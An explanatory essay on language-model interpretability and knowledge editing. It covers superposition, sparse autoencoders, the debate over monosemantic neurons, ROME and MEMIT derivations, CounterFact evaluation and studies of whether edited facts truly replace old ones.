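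A small example, which comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) and which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* retells for general readers, has two neurons representing five concepts. The activations of two neurons are the coordinates of a point in a plane. The plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but five directions fit if they are 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon:

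| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The first neuron is positive for A, B and E and negative for C and D, so it can't identify the concept alone. But the network can tell the concepts apart by using both neurons. To test for A, it multiplies each activation by A's matching coordinate and adds the results. This gives 1 when A is present and at most 0.31 when one of the others is present, so a threshold of 0.5 works.

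The scheme fails if B and E occur together. Their coordinates add up to (0.62, 0), which gives a score of 0.62 for A and only 0.19 each for B and E. The network would wrongly detect A and miss B and E. Superposition is therefore useful only when concepts rarely occur together. Thousands of neurons leave far more room for concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

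Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Superposition produces such neurons, but it isn't the only possible cause, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues. For example, two neurons could represent just two concepts along the diagonals of the plane formed by their activations. Each neuron would then respond to both concepts, even though the network has enough dimensions to give each concept its own neuron.

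Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the mixing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a language model with a single layer, where one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a long learned list:

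$$h \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

The strengths $f_j$ are positive or zero. Training penalises the error of the approximation and the total strength, which pushes most of the $f_j$ to zero for any one input. Bricken and colleagues obtained more than 4,000 such directions, or features, from 512 neurons. Many of these features have a recognisable topic.

Of the tools so far, sparse autoencoders come closest to listing what a network has stored, since nobody has to name the topics in advance. But somebody has to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the features can have unpredictable gaps. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on the field, cites a finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of detecting and steering concepts. A more basic worry is that sparse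 autoencoders can find interpretable-looking features in networks whose weights are still random. Such networks have learned nothing, so some of the structure may come from the input text.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. The dispute that followed is about how often a neuron has only one function.

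Much of the case for superposition rested on examples from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99–100% were after he retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same.

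He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect further, related patterns during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", and the first and last of these seem unrelated without the step between them.

Cammarata preliminarily estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Counting poles rather than neurons makes the result look cleaner, because a neuron with one job in each direction counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to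 other voyages and to steam engines.

In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues ran more systematic tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons in the experts chosen for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drove each neuron's strong activations and what later components did with its output, and grouped the cases by function. Most neurons had one function or one that clearly dominated.

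AI agents also wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that a neuron responds to from random texts with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random texts seldom resemble the passages a neuron responds to. In a harder test, replacing a switched-off neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

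Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, defend neurons as interpretable units by examining their outputs. They applied the Jacobian lens to each neuron's output vector, which is part of the weights. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. An output vector also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. By this standard, even their "John" neuron has one consistent output.

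Neel Nanda called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks it defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. This seems to me the central difficulty, because people can find a common theme in almost any set of examples after seeing them.

 A description earns more trust when it predicts the neuron's response to new inputs, which is what Tigges and colleagues tried to test.

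Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, objects to comparing the 1.7% from 2023 with the 90%, as many readers did. The first figure was for GPT-2 XL and the second is for Qwen3-32B, and the tools and the standard also changed in between. Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's description would reveal this.

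*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) independently checked the sparsity result by measuring how many neurons 23 open models must keep at each token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A larger model may therefore have cleaner neurons but still give a reader many more to examine. inneratom-ai has planned a test of the 90% estimate itself but has not yet published it.

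### From readable neurons to readable facts

Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, identifying a neuron's topic isn't enough to read a fact from it. Suppose a neuron responds to the Eiffel Tower and makes "Paris" more likely. It might help the model answer where the tower stands, or it might only reflect how often the two names appear together. In a real example, the output of the neuron that adds "John" doesn't by itself show that John is the supposed author of a Gospel. A model also usually assembles a fact from many neurons, so a reader would have to know which ones to combine.

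Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November, with 1.3 million explanations from its community. Someone could search it for neurons related to Paris, but it doesn't list what the models have stored about the city.

Elhelo and Geva (2025) came closer to reading relations from weights in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They combined an attention head's weights with the model's token vectors to make a table. Each row stands for a token the head might read, each column for a token it might promote, and each entry for the strength of the link between them. To check whether a head maps countries to capitals, they counted how often the right capital was among the strongest entries in a country's row. They could also infer what a head does from its strongest entries, without choosing a relation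 first. Neither method requires input text.

However, the method leaves out the MLP layers, and it works best for names that are single tokens. "Eiffel Tower" is several tokens, which the model has to combine in its early layers before it can retrieve what it has stored about the tower.

The largest inventories of a model's facts come from asking it questions. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about one person, then for facts about everything named in the answers, and so on. They collected about 100 million statements on 2.9 million subjects. Because the inventory is built entirely from the model's answers, it includes any fabrications in them and lacks any stored facts that the questions didn't elicit. No comparable inventory appears to have been drawn from weights alone.

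### How much a weight can hold

Estimates of storage capacity roughly indicate how long a complete list of a network's stored content could be. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated that a model can store up to two bits per weight. They generated facts at random, so they knew exactly how many bits the facts contained, and used the trained models' predictions to work out how many of those bits the models had learned. The estimate applies when each fact appears around 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, the limit was about one bit per weight.

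In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings and estimated that they memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. Random strings have no patterns to generalise from, so whatever a model learns about them is memorisation. This estimate counts any information about the training data, while the other counts only facts that a model can produce from a name.

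GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion weights, so at two bits per weight it could hold three billion bits, enough for 150 million facts if an average fact takes 20 bits. The real number is probably much lower, because many facts appeared only a few times in the training data and the weights also have to store grammar and skills. An auditor who had extracted a million facts would have no good way to tell whether the list was nearly complete or only a small fraction of the total.

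## How a change to the weights rewrites one fact

Rewriting one fact requires much less knowledge of a network than listing everything it stores. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an editor needs a layer to change, the activation pattern that the tower's name produces there, and an output from that layer that makes the model answer "Rome". Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues developed along with causal tracing, finds these and then computes new weights for one MLP layer. On GPT-2 XL, the whole edit takes about two seconds on a single graphics processor.

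ROME is one of the locate-then-edit methods, which pick MLP layers and use a formula to compute the change to their weights. It treats a layer's output matrix $W$ as a linear associative memory, which returns a value for each key. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers, one for each neuron, and a value has 1,600.

### The layer and the key

Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL because MLP layers around there had the strongest effects in causal tracing. They also tried edits at many other layers and token positions. Edits at the last token of the subject worked best, and these carried over to reworded prompts most often at layer 18.

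A fixed layer is convenient because tracing a single fact can lead to different layers. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used the tool for trying out edits that they present in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* to trace the tower's link to Paris in GPT-2 XL. The trace led to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how they worded the prompt.

To get the key, the editor lets the model read "Eiffel Tower" after various short random openings and records the activations of the layer's neurons at the last token of the name. The key is the average:

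$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $x_j$ is one of the $N$ openings, and $k(\cdot)$ is the neurons' activations at the subject's last token. The openings matter because the words before the subject affect these activations. When Meng and colleagues left out the openings, the overall test score fell from 89.2 to 86.1 out of 100.

The words after the name don't affect the key, because in these models a token position receives information only from earlier positions. The key at "Tower" is therefore the same whether the name is followed by "is located in the city of" or by words about the tower's height. The key identifies the subject, and everything specific to the relation has to go into the value.

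### The search for a value

Nobody knows how to write down a list of 1,600 numbers that means "located in Rome", so ROME searches for one. The editor replaces the layer's output at "Tower" with a trial vector $z$ and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains networks, then changes $z$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o_* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

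In the first term, $o_*$ is the new object ("Rome"), $p$ is the prompt, and $P_z$ is the model's probability while $z$ is in place. The term is about 4.6 if "Rome" has a probability of 1%, and about 0.05 if it has 95%. In the second term, $p'$ is the prompt "Eiffel Tower is a", and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $z$ moves the model's next-word predictions from the original probabilities, $P$. $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts. Without it, the search might find a vector that makes the model treat the tower as an Italian restaurant.

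The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the total falls to 0.05. It produces the new value, $v_*$, but no weights have changed yet.

To replace "Paris" with "Rome", the ROME editor produces a vector of 1,600 numbers. Unlike a database entry, the vector has no manual that explains how to read it. The only evidence that it means "Rome" is that the model answers "Rome" when it receives it. The search compares trial vectors by their effect on two prompts and their random openings. Several vectors might do equally well on those prompts but have different effects on questions about the tower's country or builder.

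Benz and colleagues give an example in which an injected value behaves differently from a learned one. They read the model's predictions at each layer, as the logit lens does. When the unedited GPT-2 XL was given the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", a word connected with South Africa first appeared among its predictions at layer 39, and "South" became the top word at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 that moved his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. If the edit had only swapped one stored country for another, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. This is only one example, although editing layer 7 instead gave similar results. The difference may arise because the search favours any vector that makes the answer likely, including one that pushes towards it much harder than a learned value would.

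### Inserting the pair

The editor now has a key and a value and has to change $W$ so that the key returns the value. Write $W'$ for the new matrix and $\Delta = W' - W$ for the change. The requirement is

$$(W + \Delta)\,k_* = v_*$$

Many different changes satisfy this. ROME picks the one that disturbs the layer's other outputs least. Suppose $K$ is a matrix whose columns are typical keys. The change alters the outputs for these keys by $\Delta K$, so the editor wants the smallest possible sum of squares $\|\Delta K\|^2$ that still meets the requirement. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the requirement to the quantity being minimised, multiplied by an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

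$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta K\|^2 - \Lambda^{T}\big((W+\Delta)k_* - v_*\big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is zero, which gives

$$\Delta\, K K^{T} = \Lambda\, k_*^{T}$$

Let $C = KK^{T}$. This matrix is symmetric, and if it has an inverse, multiplying both sides by the inverse gives $\Delta = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$. Putting this into the requirement leaves one equation for $\Lambda$:

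$$Wk_* + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_* = v_* \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The new matrix is therefore

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Meng and colleagues derive the same formula from the stronger assumption that training has already made $W$ the best possible memory for its old keys and values.

The vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one the layer currently returns for the tower. The row $(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$ determines how much of this gap the layer adds for any key that comes in. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the tower's own key receives exactly the whole gap. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

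$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

If the fraction is zero, the edit does not change the output for that key. If it is one half, the edit adds half of the change from Paris to Rome to that output.

The matrix $C$ summarises which keys are typical. Meng and colleagues don't know which keys GPT-2 XL has stored, so they estimate $C$ from 100,000 activation patterns recorded while the model processes Wikipedia text. The patterns come from all kinds of words, including "the" and "of".

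The edit can alter nearly all of the roughly ten million weights in $W$, but every row of $\Delta$ is a multiple of the same row. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name. The whole change is determined by 8,000 numbers, 6,400 for the row and 1,600 for the multipliers.

### A worked example

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. The first number of a value pushes towards "Paris" and the second towards "Rome". The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and the Colosseum's is (0, 1). At the start, $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, so the layer pushes the tower towards Paris and the Colosseum towards Rome. Let $C$ be the identity matrix too, which means typical keys point in all directions equally often.

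The editor wants $k_* = (1, 0)$ to return $v_* = (0, 1)$. The gap is $(0, 1) - (1, 0) = (-1, 1)$, the row $(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$ is $(1, 0)$, and the denominator is 1. The change and the new matrix are

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The tower's key now returns (0, 1), as intended, and the Colosseum's key still returns (0, 1). But a third landmark's key, (0.6, 0.8), overlaps with the tower's. It used to return (0.6, 0.8) and now returns (0, 1.4), because the edit unintentionally moved the landmark's entire Paris component, 0.6, to Rome.

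A different $C$ changes which keys the edit disturbs. In an extreme case, almost all typical keys point in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The row $(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$ is then almost exactly proportional to $(1, -0.75)$, whose product with (0.6, 0.8) is zero. The new matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The third landmark keeps its old value, but the edit now damages the value stored for the Colosseum.

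| Key | Before the edit | After, all directions equally common | After, (0.6, 0.8) very common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), Colosseum | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| (0.6, 0.8), third landmark | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |

So $C$ protects common keys by letting the outputs for rare ones change more. With only two dimensions, the editor can't protect both of the other landmarks. Keys with 6,400 numbers make it much easier to change one fact without disturbing others, but the layer also has far more keys to protect.

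### Many facts over several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its results get worse as edits accumulate. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found that ROME still performed well after ten edits to GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, but was getting worse by 32. Their new method, MEMIT, computes many edits together and spreads the weight changes across several layers.

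For a single layer, let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of all the facts to change and the columns of $V_1$ their new values. MEMIT doesn't require every key to return its new value exactly. It minimises the squared errors on the new pairs plus the squared changes to the old ones, and the solution is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

where $R$ collects the gaps for all the facts. $C_0$ plays the same part as $C$ in ROME, except that its size now matters too, since it determines how strongly the old pairs count against the new ones. A typical setting gives them the weight of 15,000 typical keys.

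In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity matrix, this formula makes the tower's key return (0.5, 0.5), halfway between Paris and Rome. If the old pairs count a tenth as much, the result is about (0.09, 0.91), close to the requested (0, 1). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of the same objective. ROME requires the new pairs to be stored exactly, while MEMIT balances them against the old ones. As the new pairs count more and more, MEMIT approaches ROME. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that ROME does better on reworded prompts when there are only a few edits because of its strict requirement.

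To spread the edits across layers, MEMIT first searches for a target vector for each fact, much as ROME does, but this vector replaces the whole residual stream at the last layer of a chosen range (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). MEMIT then updates these layers in order. Layer 3 gets new weights meant to cover a sixth of the distance to the target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 covers the rest. If every update worked exactly as intended, each layer would cover one sixth of the original distance. Because changing one layer alters what later layers receive, MEMIT runs the model again after each update and recalculates the keys and the remaining distances.

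MEMIT spreads its edits across several layers because causal tracing had suggested a range of layers rather than a single one, and because earlier work had found small changes to weights less harmful than large ones.

Computing edits together also works better on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, report that MEMIT was still effective after 10,000 edits in a single batch but had failed by 2,000 when the edits arrived one after another.

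### CounterFact and its scores

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test whether an edit does more than make a model repeat a phrase. An older test, zsRE, measures side effects using unrelated facts chosen at random. GPT-2 XL's accuracy on these facts was 24.2% both before and after a ROME edit. This is a weak check because an edit is most likely to damage closely related facts, such as those about other places in Paris.

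CounterFact contains 21,919 records. Each has a true fact and a false one to replace it, so that a model can't pass just by giving the answer it would have given before the edit. Each record also has two paraphrases of the editing prompt and usually ten neighbourhood prompts about related subjects, which for the Eiffel Tower might be the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées.

Three scores come from comparing two probabilities after the edit, that of the new object $o_*$ and that of the true object $o_c$:

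- Efficacy is the share of editing prompts for which $P[o_*] > P[o_c]$.
- The paraphrase score, which researchers often call generalisation, is the same share for the paraphrases.
- The neighbourhood score, also known as specificity, is the share of neighbourhood prompts for which $P[o_c] > P[o_*]$, so the model still prefers the true answer.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, $3 / (1/\text{ES} + 1/\text{PS} + 1/\text{NS})$, which is low if any one of them is low. For example, ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J scored 100.0, 96.6 and 10.3, because the model learned the new answer but also gave it for the neighbours. The plain average of these scores is 69, but the harmonic mean is 25.5.

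The results from 2022 were impressive. The first three rows of this table come from tests that inserted one fact at a time into GPT-2 XL, using 7,500 records. The last three come from inserting 10,000 facts into a single copy of GPT-J.

| Model and method | Edited prompt (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
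| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME 10,000 times in a row | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

The unedited rows are the right baseline for the neighbours. GPT-2 XL gave the true answer the higher probability for only 78.1% of them before editing, so a ROME edit lowered the score by less than three points. MEMIT's 10,000 edits lowered the neighbour score by nearly ten points. The scores of about 50% for repeated ROME are at chance level, which suggests that the edited model no longer distinguished between the two objects.

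CounterFact also scores the text that an edited model writes. The consistency score measures how closely the text resembles Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the new object is true, and the fluency score drops when the model repeats itself. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and text from models edited with a form of fine-tuning that limits how far each weight can move. They judged ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact 1.8 times as often as the fine-tuned models' text, but found it somewhat less fluent.

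### Newer models and stricter tests

Later editing methods reach similar scores on newer models. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that adds protection for old facts. The edited model scored 99.3% on the edited prompts and 93.4% on the paraphrases, but its neighbourhood score fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, a much larger drop than ROME's after a single edit. These three scores closely match the originally published results, but Suresh and Hariharan measured a consistency score of 3.4, against the published 32.4, and did not find out why.

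ROME can also edit models that write by filling in masked words rather than producing one token after another. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied it at layer 7 of two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Edits consistently carried over better to paraphrases when the prompts included versions with the relation masked. This fits with how ROME searches for a value, since the result can only be as general as the prompts used in the search.

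How well an edit appears to work also depends heavily on how researchers collect the model's answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared two procedures. The usual one in editing research relies on teacher forcing, in which the model is given the right answer's earlier tokens while it predicts the later ones. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model is given "Horacio" before it has to produce "Coppola", even if it would have started with a different name. No token in such a test depends on what the model has just produced (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026). The usual procedure also compares only as many tokens as the right answer has, so it ignores whatever the model would add afterwards.

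In the second procedure, the model writes its own answer until it stops, and another language model judges whether the answer is right. Yang and colleagues used both procedures on CounterFact and on QAEdit, a collection of ordinary questions from existing question-answering tests. For QAEdit, they kept the questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly and inserted the right answers into the model. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model and used a corrected version of ROME.

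| Test on Llama-3-8B | ROME, teacher forcing | ROME, free answer | MEMIT, teacher forcing | MEMIT, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, edited prompt | 99.9% | 87.7% | 99.8% | 88.2% |
| CounterFact, paraphrases | 42.2% | 49.1% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit, edited question | 98.7% | 69.1% | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| QAEdit, rephrased question | 86.5% | 57.0% | 88.6% | 56.6% |

ROME's success rate on the edited questions in QAEdit falls by about 30 percentage points when the model has to answer by itself. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the inflation in test scores to teacher forcing and to cutting the answer at the right length. Adding instructions and context to the question had little effect alone, lowering ROME's score from 98.5% to 93.0%.

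The headline success rate for Llama-2-7b-chat, 38.5%, is an average over six methods, and it understates how well locate-then-edit methods work. Two of these, ROME and MEMIT, reached 58.5% and 55.2%, while GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, reached only 1.2%.

On CounterFact paraphrases, ROME scores 42% on Llama-3-8B, far below its 96% on GPT-2 XL, but both the models and the measures differ. The original score only requires "Rome" to be more likely than "Paris", whereas Yang and colleagues check whether the model's predictions match the new answer. A model that gives "London" a probability of 40%, "Rome" 2% and "Paris" 1% passes the original test and fails theirs.

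### What the standard scores miss

The same weakness affects the neighbourhood score. If an edit makes the model place the Louvre in London, the mistake doesn't lower the score as long as "Paris" remains more likely than "Rome". *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts also share some wording with the editing prompt, so a bad score might reflect similar words instead of related facts. The study therefore added one set of prompts with the same wording and another with very different wording.

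CounterFact's paraphrases reword the relation but keep the subject's name. ROME's key comes from that name, so these rewordings should be the easiest for it. A question about "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built" may not produce the key. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits models' moral judgements, found that ROME scored at least 0.46 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when prompts reworded the action being judged than when they reworded the relation, probably because the edit depends on a particular subject.

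Neighbourhood prompts are always about other subjects, so they can't detect damage to the model's other stored facts about the tower. Such damage is possible because every question about the tower can trigger the new value, and "Eiffel Tower is a" is the only prompt in the search that guards against it. Meng and colleagues saw some of this damage in texts written by edited models. After an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL once described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Other texts were more encouraging. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model put Loch Lomond nearby, so it had connected the new location with other things it had stored.

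An edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. The three scores don't test the reverse direction or conclusions that depend on the new fact. More recent evaluations have begun to fill these gaps. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports CounterFact scores beside accuracy on questions that require combining several facts. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also adds such questions, and it tests whether the old answer comes back with multiple-choice questions that offer the old answer, the new one, an unrelated one and "uncertain".

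## Whether a rewritten fact replaces the old one

A good CounterFact score shows that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome prefers "Rome" on a small set of prompts. For the new fact to replace the old one, the weights must also no longer link the tower to Paris, and the model must use the new location wherever it used the old one.

If Rome has replaced Paris as the Eiffel Tower's location, the edited model should suggest a flight or a long train journey from the Louvre to the tower, not a walk along the Seine. When asked what else there is to see near the tower, it should include Roman sights such as the Colosseum. When asked for the tallest structure in Paris, it should name something other than the Eiffel Tower, perhaps the Montparnasse Tower. This last question is especially hard for ROME because it doesn't contain the tower's name.

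A wrong answer to any of these shows that the model isn't using the new fact consistently. Even if every answer is right, the old fact might still be stored, with the edit only overriding it. To find out, researchers have to disturb the edit and check whether the model gives the old answer again.

### Switching edits off with a mask

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a small set of weights that edits of all kinds depend on. They trained a mask, a grid $K$ with one entry for each weight in the edited layer. An entry of 0 sets that weight to zero and an entry of 1 leaves it alone, so the layer's new weights are

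$$W_{\text{pruned}} = W' \odot K$$

where $W'$ holds the edited weights and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. They used the same mask for 3,000 different ROME edits, each in its own copy of the model. Training pushed the mask to make the old object about 20 times as likely as the new one, to keep the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model, and to zero no more than about a tenth of the weights.

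They then applied the finished mask to 1,700 edits not used in training. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once for training and another 1,000 for testing, and masked only the last of the edited layers.

| Method and model | Weights of the layer set to zero | Old object more likely than new | Same top prediction as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
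| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, GPT-2 XL ranked the old object above the new one after only 0.2% of ROME edits and 7.2% of MEMIT edits. The mask also repaired some of the damage ROME had done to the model's general ability. Editing had raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7.

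The results on unseen edits are the important ones because a mask with millions of entries could store the old answers to its 3,000 training edits. The mask contains nothing about where an unseen landmark is, so if the model gives the right city again, that information must have come from the rest of the network.

On average, edits to GPT-2 XL changed the weights that the mask zeroed by only about a tenth as much as weights across the whole layer, so the mask doesn't simply undo an edit's largest changes. Zeroing the most heavily changed weights also works, but Holmov and colleagues had to remove 30% of the layer that way to reverse over 90% of the edits.

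### How an edit could win without erasing anything

Holmov and colleagues attribute these results to what they call overattention. They measured how much each layer adds to an answer's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added about 35 times as much to the new answer as it had added to the old one in the unedited model (4.55 against 0.13). Attention heads in later layers then carried this amplified signal to the end of the prompt, and their contributions rose steeply, while those of the later MLP layers changed much less. On this account, the model gives the new answer because its signal is so strong, and the parts of the network that supply the old answer are still active.

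The probabilities in GPT-2 XL fit this account. The unedited model gave the old answer an average probability of 4.5%, while the ROME-edited model gave the new one 87%. In Llama-3.2 the increase came later, mostly in the attention contributions of layers 19 to 21, and was much smaller. The new answer had an average probability of about 0.02%, compared with about 0.002% for the old one. It still seems fair to call the new answer "amplified" there, but it hardly dominates.

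With the mask in place, the extra attention contributions disappeared in both models and the later MLP layers behaved roughly as they had before the edit. This supports the idea that edits depend on a strong signal passing through attention. It doesn't quite show that later heads attend more to the tower, because a head's contribution can also grow when the vector it copies from the tower's position becomes larger, even if the weight it gives that position stays the same.

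In a further experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while ROME made new edits. The success rate dropped from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the weights the mask removes. That is probably too strong, since more than a third of the edits still worked. ROME also computes the new weights on the assumption that the layer will use all of them, so a mask that zeroes a tenth of them would interfere with the edit even if those weights had no special role. A random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from this interference.

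### What a reversed edit tells us about the old fact

Holmov and colleagues infer that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts and don't overwrite them. The two-number layer from the worked ROME example helps to show how far the evidence supports this. After the edit, its weights were

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the tower's key, (1, 0), returned (0, 1), a push towards Rome. If a mask zeroes the lower left entry, the same key returns (0, 0). The layer now pushes towards neither city. If several other layers each push a little towards Paris, "Paris" wins again, even though this layer's old contribution never came back.

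A successful reversal is therefore possible even if the edit wiped out the edited layer's share of the fact. It does suggest that the network as a whole kept the fact, as one would expect if many components each supply part of it. The edit would then have overwritten one share and outweighed the others. Whether or not the edited layer kept its share, the edit has failed if the goal was to remove Paris from the weights.

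It is also unclear how much the mask recovers. Its main score has the same weakness as CounterFact's because it only compares two objects. But the unedited GPT-2 XL ranked the true object higher in only about 78% of the CounterFact records that Meng and colleagues used, so although the records differ, a score of 82% probably leaves little room for improvement. The match in top predictions is a stricter test of whether the model's old behaviour has returned. It doesn't test whether the model gives the right answer, because GPT-2 XL's top prediction is often something else.

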